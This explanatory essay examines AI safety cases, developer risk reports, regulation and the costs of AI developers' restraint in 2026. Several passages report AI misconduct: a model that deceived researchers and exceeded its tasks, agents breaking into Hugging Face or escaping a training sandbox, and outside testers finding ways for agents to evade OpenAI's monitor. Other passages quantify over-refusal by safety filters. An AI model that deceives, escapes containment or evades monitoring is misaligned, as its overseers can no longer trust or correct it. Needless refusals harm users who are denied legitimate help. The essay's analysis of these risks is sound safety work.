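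Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers will produce convincing safety cases when they matter most. He gives a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime as an example of a strict limit. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he sees less than a 20% chance that they will produce a safety case that meets this limit. They would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments and show that it isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

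Greenblatt thinks he might still put the chance of scheming at 3% even if all the evidence were favourable. Reaching 0.25% would take another twelvefold reduction. Safeguards might provide some of it, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive. He also doesn't expect companies to stop if they lack a safety case, and often wouldn't want a relatively responsible one to stop while others continued.

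One recent change fits that prediction. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Greenblatt also objects that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason badly, which is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. He would rather have developers gather evidence and estimate the risk, whatever it turns out to be. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should do this throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod safety case shows how easily firms depart from it.

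Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases largely for their flexibility. The developer must show that the system is safe enough, and following a standard or using the best available tests is not sufficient evidence by itself. But the developer can replace an obsolete test without waiting for a new rule. This freedom also lets a developer choose favourable evidence, so the method depends on reviewers who can ask for more evidence.

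### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the models it had in mid-July, argues from eight main claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. A model is misaligned if it acts on goals its developer did not intend. The claims combine arguments about the models' inability to cause such harm, the safeguards around them and their trustworthiness. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in most situations without the company knowing, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one were.

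Putting numbers on these phrases shows how much the risk depends on the model's abilities. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, there would be a 0.8% chance that a model was badly misaligned and the safeguards would fail. These percentages are only an illustration, but 0.8% would be far too high for a possible catastrophe. The risk could still be low if the model was unable to cause one.

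Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

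So METR's agreement is reassuring about those models but much less so about their successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to The Next Web, Anthropic's own rating was still "very low" in February 2026 but rose to "low" in August.

METR's review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November METR published a second review, for which it had much more access, on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. In May, METR (2026)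 had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

METR's greater access as a reviewer did not help the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

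METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for addressing misalignment than an assessment of one model at its public release. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most demanding kind of safety case requires a mathematical proof. This approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model contains the equations for how current flows and the range of possible demand. The specification requires every power line to stay within its rated current. The verifier checks that the AI's plan meets this limit at every level of demand in the range.

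Engineers can build a world model of a power grid because they understand the physics. But the effects of a chatbot's answer depend on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody has equations for that. The usual reply is to make the model cover everything that could plausibly happen, but this restricts what the AI can do. If a line is rated for 1,000 amps and demand may exceed the forecast by 15%, the AI can plan for only about 870 amps. The wider the uncertainty, the less of the grid's capacity it can use. For a chatbot, the range of plausible consequences may be so wide that no useful answer can be shown to be safe.

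Writing the specification is harder still for a general-purpose system, because "harm", unlike a rated current, is not a number. Supporters of the approach suggest forbidding only large and obvious harms, to avoid having to define good behaviour in general. But an attacker could get around such a rule by splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover what someone could do with all the answers together, including answers from other models.

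Frontier models are far too large for existing verification methods, which struggle even with small image networks. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are for much simpler software. One way around this is to verify the model's output instead of the model. The AI would produce a control program for the grid along with a proof that the program is safe. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so it wouldn't matter how the AI found them or whether the AI was trustworthy.

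This reply has become stronger as AI models have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, and automation could remove much of that work. Automation does little for the other two parts, the world model and the specification. If the world model is wrong or the specification is incomplete, a disaster can still happen even when the proof is flawless.

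As of 2026, the approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems with well-understood physics. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Its possible uses include electricity grids. No developer has produced such a guarantee for a frontier model.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan by the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, that is less ambitious than proof. Researchers would estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by analysing the algorithm it has learned. They would track the structure that appears in the network during training and use it to improve the estimate. They could then train the model to lower the estimated risk. If this worked, they could estimate the probability of a failure that had never occurred in a test, which certifiers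 of flight software have never been able to do. But the estimate also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, which is hard to provide when attackers choose inputs deliberately. Several main parts of the method don't yet exist.

### What the law requires

No American state demands anything close to proof. The EU's code of practice comes nearest to requiring a safety case.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements for the largest developers |
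|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments for new models, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
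| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Set risk limits with a safety margin, justify to the EU's AI Office why a model's risk is acceptable, report serious incidents |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain how they assess and reduce such risks, but the law sets no maximum probability for them. A developer whose framework allowed a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe could comply with the law, provided it described the framework honestly and followed it.

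New York came closer to limiting the risk itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the original bill required only reasonable safety, which is much less than a guarantee under all conditions.

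Under the EU code, a developer must define the levels of risk it considers unacceptable and go ahead only if the model keeps risk below those levels, with a margin for error. It must also describe the conditions that would invalidate its justification for doing so. This is the outline of a safety case, and the margin gives some protection against bad luck and poor tests. But the developer proposes the limits, and the code does not set a failure rate, require proof or demand a worst-case guarantee.

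Rules that hold developers to their published promises can also encourage them to promise less. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. Illinois's auditors could check each year whether a developer keeps its promises, but their audits won't strengthen vague ones.

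## What AI developers have given up for safety so far

No American law requires AI developers to prove that a model is safe, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and slowed their work for safety reasons. Most of what the public knows about what they gave up comes from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking careful.

### Models held back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. A model with a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

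In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It paused work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution: its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the time, OpenAI did not say when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). GPT-6 Astra still came out in September, so the public probably waited only weeks for it.

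OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, but that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so users went without the improvement for two months at most.

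Some of that loss has little to do with safety rules. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or opens apps without permission, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back too.

Anthropic's decision about its Mythos model is a clearer sacrifice, because the ability that made the model useful also made it dangerous. According to Scientific American, the company declined to release it publicly in spring 2026, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A limited release lets selected defenders repair their software first, while everyone else has to look for the same flaws with weaker tools. To Vima reports that some sceptics think the restriction was also a convenient way to advertise the model.

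Both companies have also delayed training. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it hasn't quantified it.

*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more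 than a few months apart.

### The price of everyday safeguards

Safeguards affect far more people than decisions to withhold a model. Anthropic has published measurements for the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025, the first version of these filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests and added about 1% to the computing. The new version runs a check that needs little computing on every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more.

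At those rates, 100 million harmless requests would lead to about 380,000 additional refusals with the first version and 50,000 with the second. The average doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. A virologist may be refused every week, while a student writing an essay on Napoleon may never be.

Safety training can reduce a model's capability more than filters do. In the 2025 study *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, then retested it on mathematics and science. Training on short, direct refusals cut its average accuracy by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that reasoned before answering cut it by only about 7 points, but was less effective at preventing the model from helping with harmful requests. Huang's team fine-tuned a small open model on a narrow set of examples. Large developers mix safety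 training with much other training, so their losses are probably smaller, but they have not published comparable figures.

Less obviously, restrictions on testing limit what a developer can learn about a model. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This protects outsiders, but the company can no longer watch how a model behaves on the real web before release. A simulated website may also be easier for the model to recognise as a test.

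### Turning a delay into lost capability

In November Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

One way to price such a delay is to use the falling cost of AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If all progress slips by D days, users pay

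13^(D/365)

times as much for the same score as they otherwise would. That is about 1.5 times for 60 days and 1.9 times for 90. A firm that would have spent $1,000 a month would spend between $1,500 and $1,900. The ratio stays the same for as long as the delay persists and costs keep falling at that rate.

This sum probably overstates the immediate loss. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could still sell the new model during the wait and use it for anything except research on improving later models. Customers would lose nothing until the next model was late.

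The price ratio also leaves out work that no available model can do. Epoch AI's index of overall capability covers some of this work. Epoch found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, reaching about 15 points a year. At that rate, the best score rises 2.5 to 3.7 points during a wait of 60 to 90 days. Neither measure includes the harm that the wait might prevent.

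The effect of a wait also builds up over successive models. Suppose that each new model makes research r times as fast as the model before it. During a wait of W days, researchers carry on with the older model and do work that the new one would have done in W/r days. Each wait therefore costs

W × (1 − 1/r) days.

If each model makes research 1.3 times as fast (r = 1.3), a 60-day wait sets research back by about 14 days, and six such waits in a row set it back by about 83. If each model doubles the speed of research, the six waits set it back by 180 days.

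Two more detailed estimates fall in this range. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies how fast AI may develop. In that model, a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own estimates for two milestones that come before superintelligence.

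| Restraint | Price of the same score if all progress slips by that long | Forecast delay to full automation of AI research | Forecast delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 1.1 times | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 1.5 to 1.9 times | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

All these estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

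According to the same forecast, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers can keep working while the run is on hold. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may therefore sacrifice the least capability of any of these restraints, even though it sounds like the biggest sacrifice. It may still be worthwhile, since Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security work.

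What a deployment delay restricts matters as much as how long it lasts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a delay that starts when a developer files a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. For 10 days, which could later rise to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing but may keep training the model. A rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would accumulate during the pause and all take effect when it ended.

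### Limits on how capable a model may be

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Unlike a waiting period, which only slows progress, these limits would cap it. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

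They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, following OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each fragment of a text the model has never seen, researchers record the probability p that it gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and

perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, meaning that GPT-3.5 was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments each time. This small difference in loss separates an early chatbot from a system that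 does original mathematics, so a limit on loss set slightly too high or too low could allow or forbid a great deal of capability.

In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Developers under such a limit would therefore probably shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one can't be compared with 0.76 at another.

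OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of the progress of those years. The blog and Ajeya Cotra of METR still support publishing the scores because they show whether pretraining is speeding up.

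In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, two years under a cap would bring about one year of ordinary progress. Each year, their models would fall further behind where they would have been without the cap. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to these companies, particularly because they would put all their effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

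### Rivals and open-weight models

A user who can't get a company's newest model can usually keep using the previous one. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale when OpenAI shelved its successor, so few customers had an urgent reason to leave. No public figures show how many left. If a company held back a model for longer, more customers would switch to rivals. As with aircraft and cars, the effect on safety would depend on how many people switched and how dangerous the alternative was.

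Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to control, because users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both averages cover a period that ended about a year ago. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier, though he says most of them compete on cost, control and speed.

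These lags are short compared with some proposed delays, though a 14-day wait would hardly change the order of developers. If American developers lost four months and their Chinese rivals lost none, a seven-month lead would shrink to three. It might shrink less, because developers of open models learn a good deal from frontier models and would probably slow somewhat too.

Competition can also weaken safety rules. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. When Anthropic loosened its own policy, Kaplan said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). One careless developer could therefore lead several careful ones to lower their standards, and their customers would get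 systems with weaker safety assurance even if they never changed supplier.

### What the restraint has bought

The engineering changes from OpenAI's slowdown include stronger isolation for research systems and wider monitoring of models that use tools during training, according to Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs. For Astra, OpenAI began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

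Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Six person-weeks of testing is very little work for a company of OpenAI's size. The Hugging Face break-in the same month would also have pushed OpenAI toward more monitoring, so the change can't be credited to the testers alone.

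No one knows whether these changes prevent accidents. They let the company see more of what its models do, and users lose much less capability than when the company withholds a model.

### Too much restraint or too little

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of frightening people about a technology it keeps racing to build. After the company called in June for a slowdown, he summed up its message as wanting the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business. He also fears that its proposals would lead to a ban on open models. Such a ban would take away the cheapest option for many organisations, but neither a waiting period nor a perplexity limit requires one.

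wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries about a full pause. Rapid progress depends on enormous investment, and investors who lose confidence may not come back, so a pause that was meant to be temporary could last for decades. The short holds of 2026 are no test of this argument, because research and spending continued through them.

The opposite criticism is that developers have given up almost nothing. Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After the 14-day commitment, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

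In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks very low risk would take many years of extra work.

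They disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that his 60-day wait would provide about four months.
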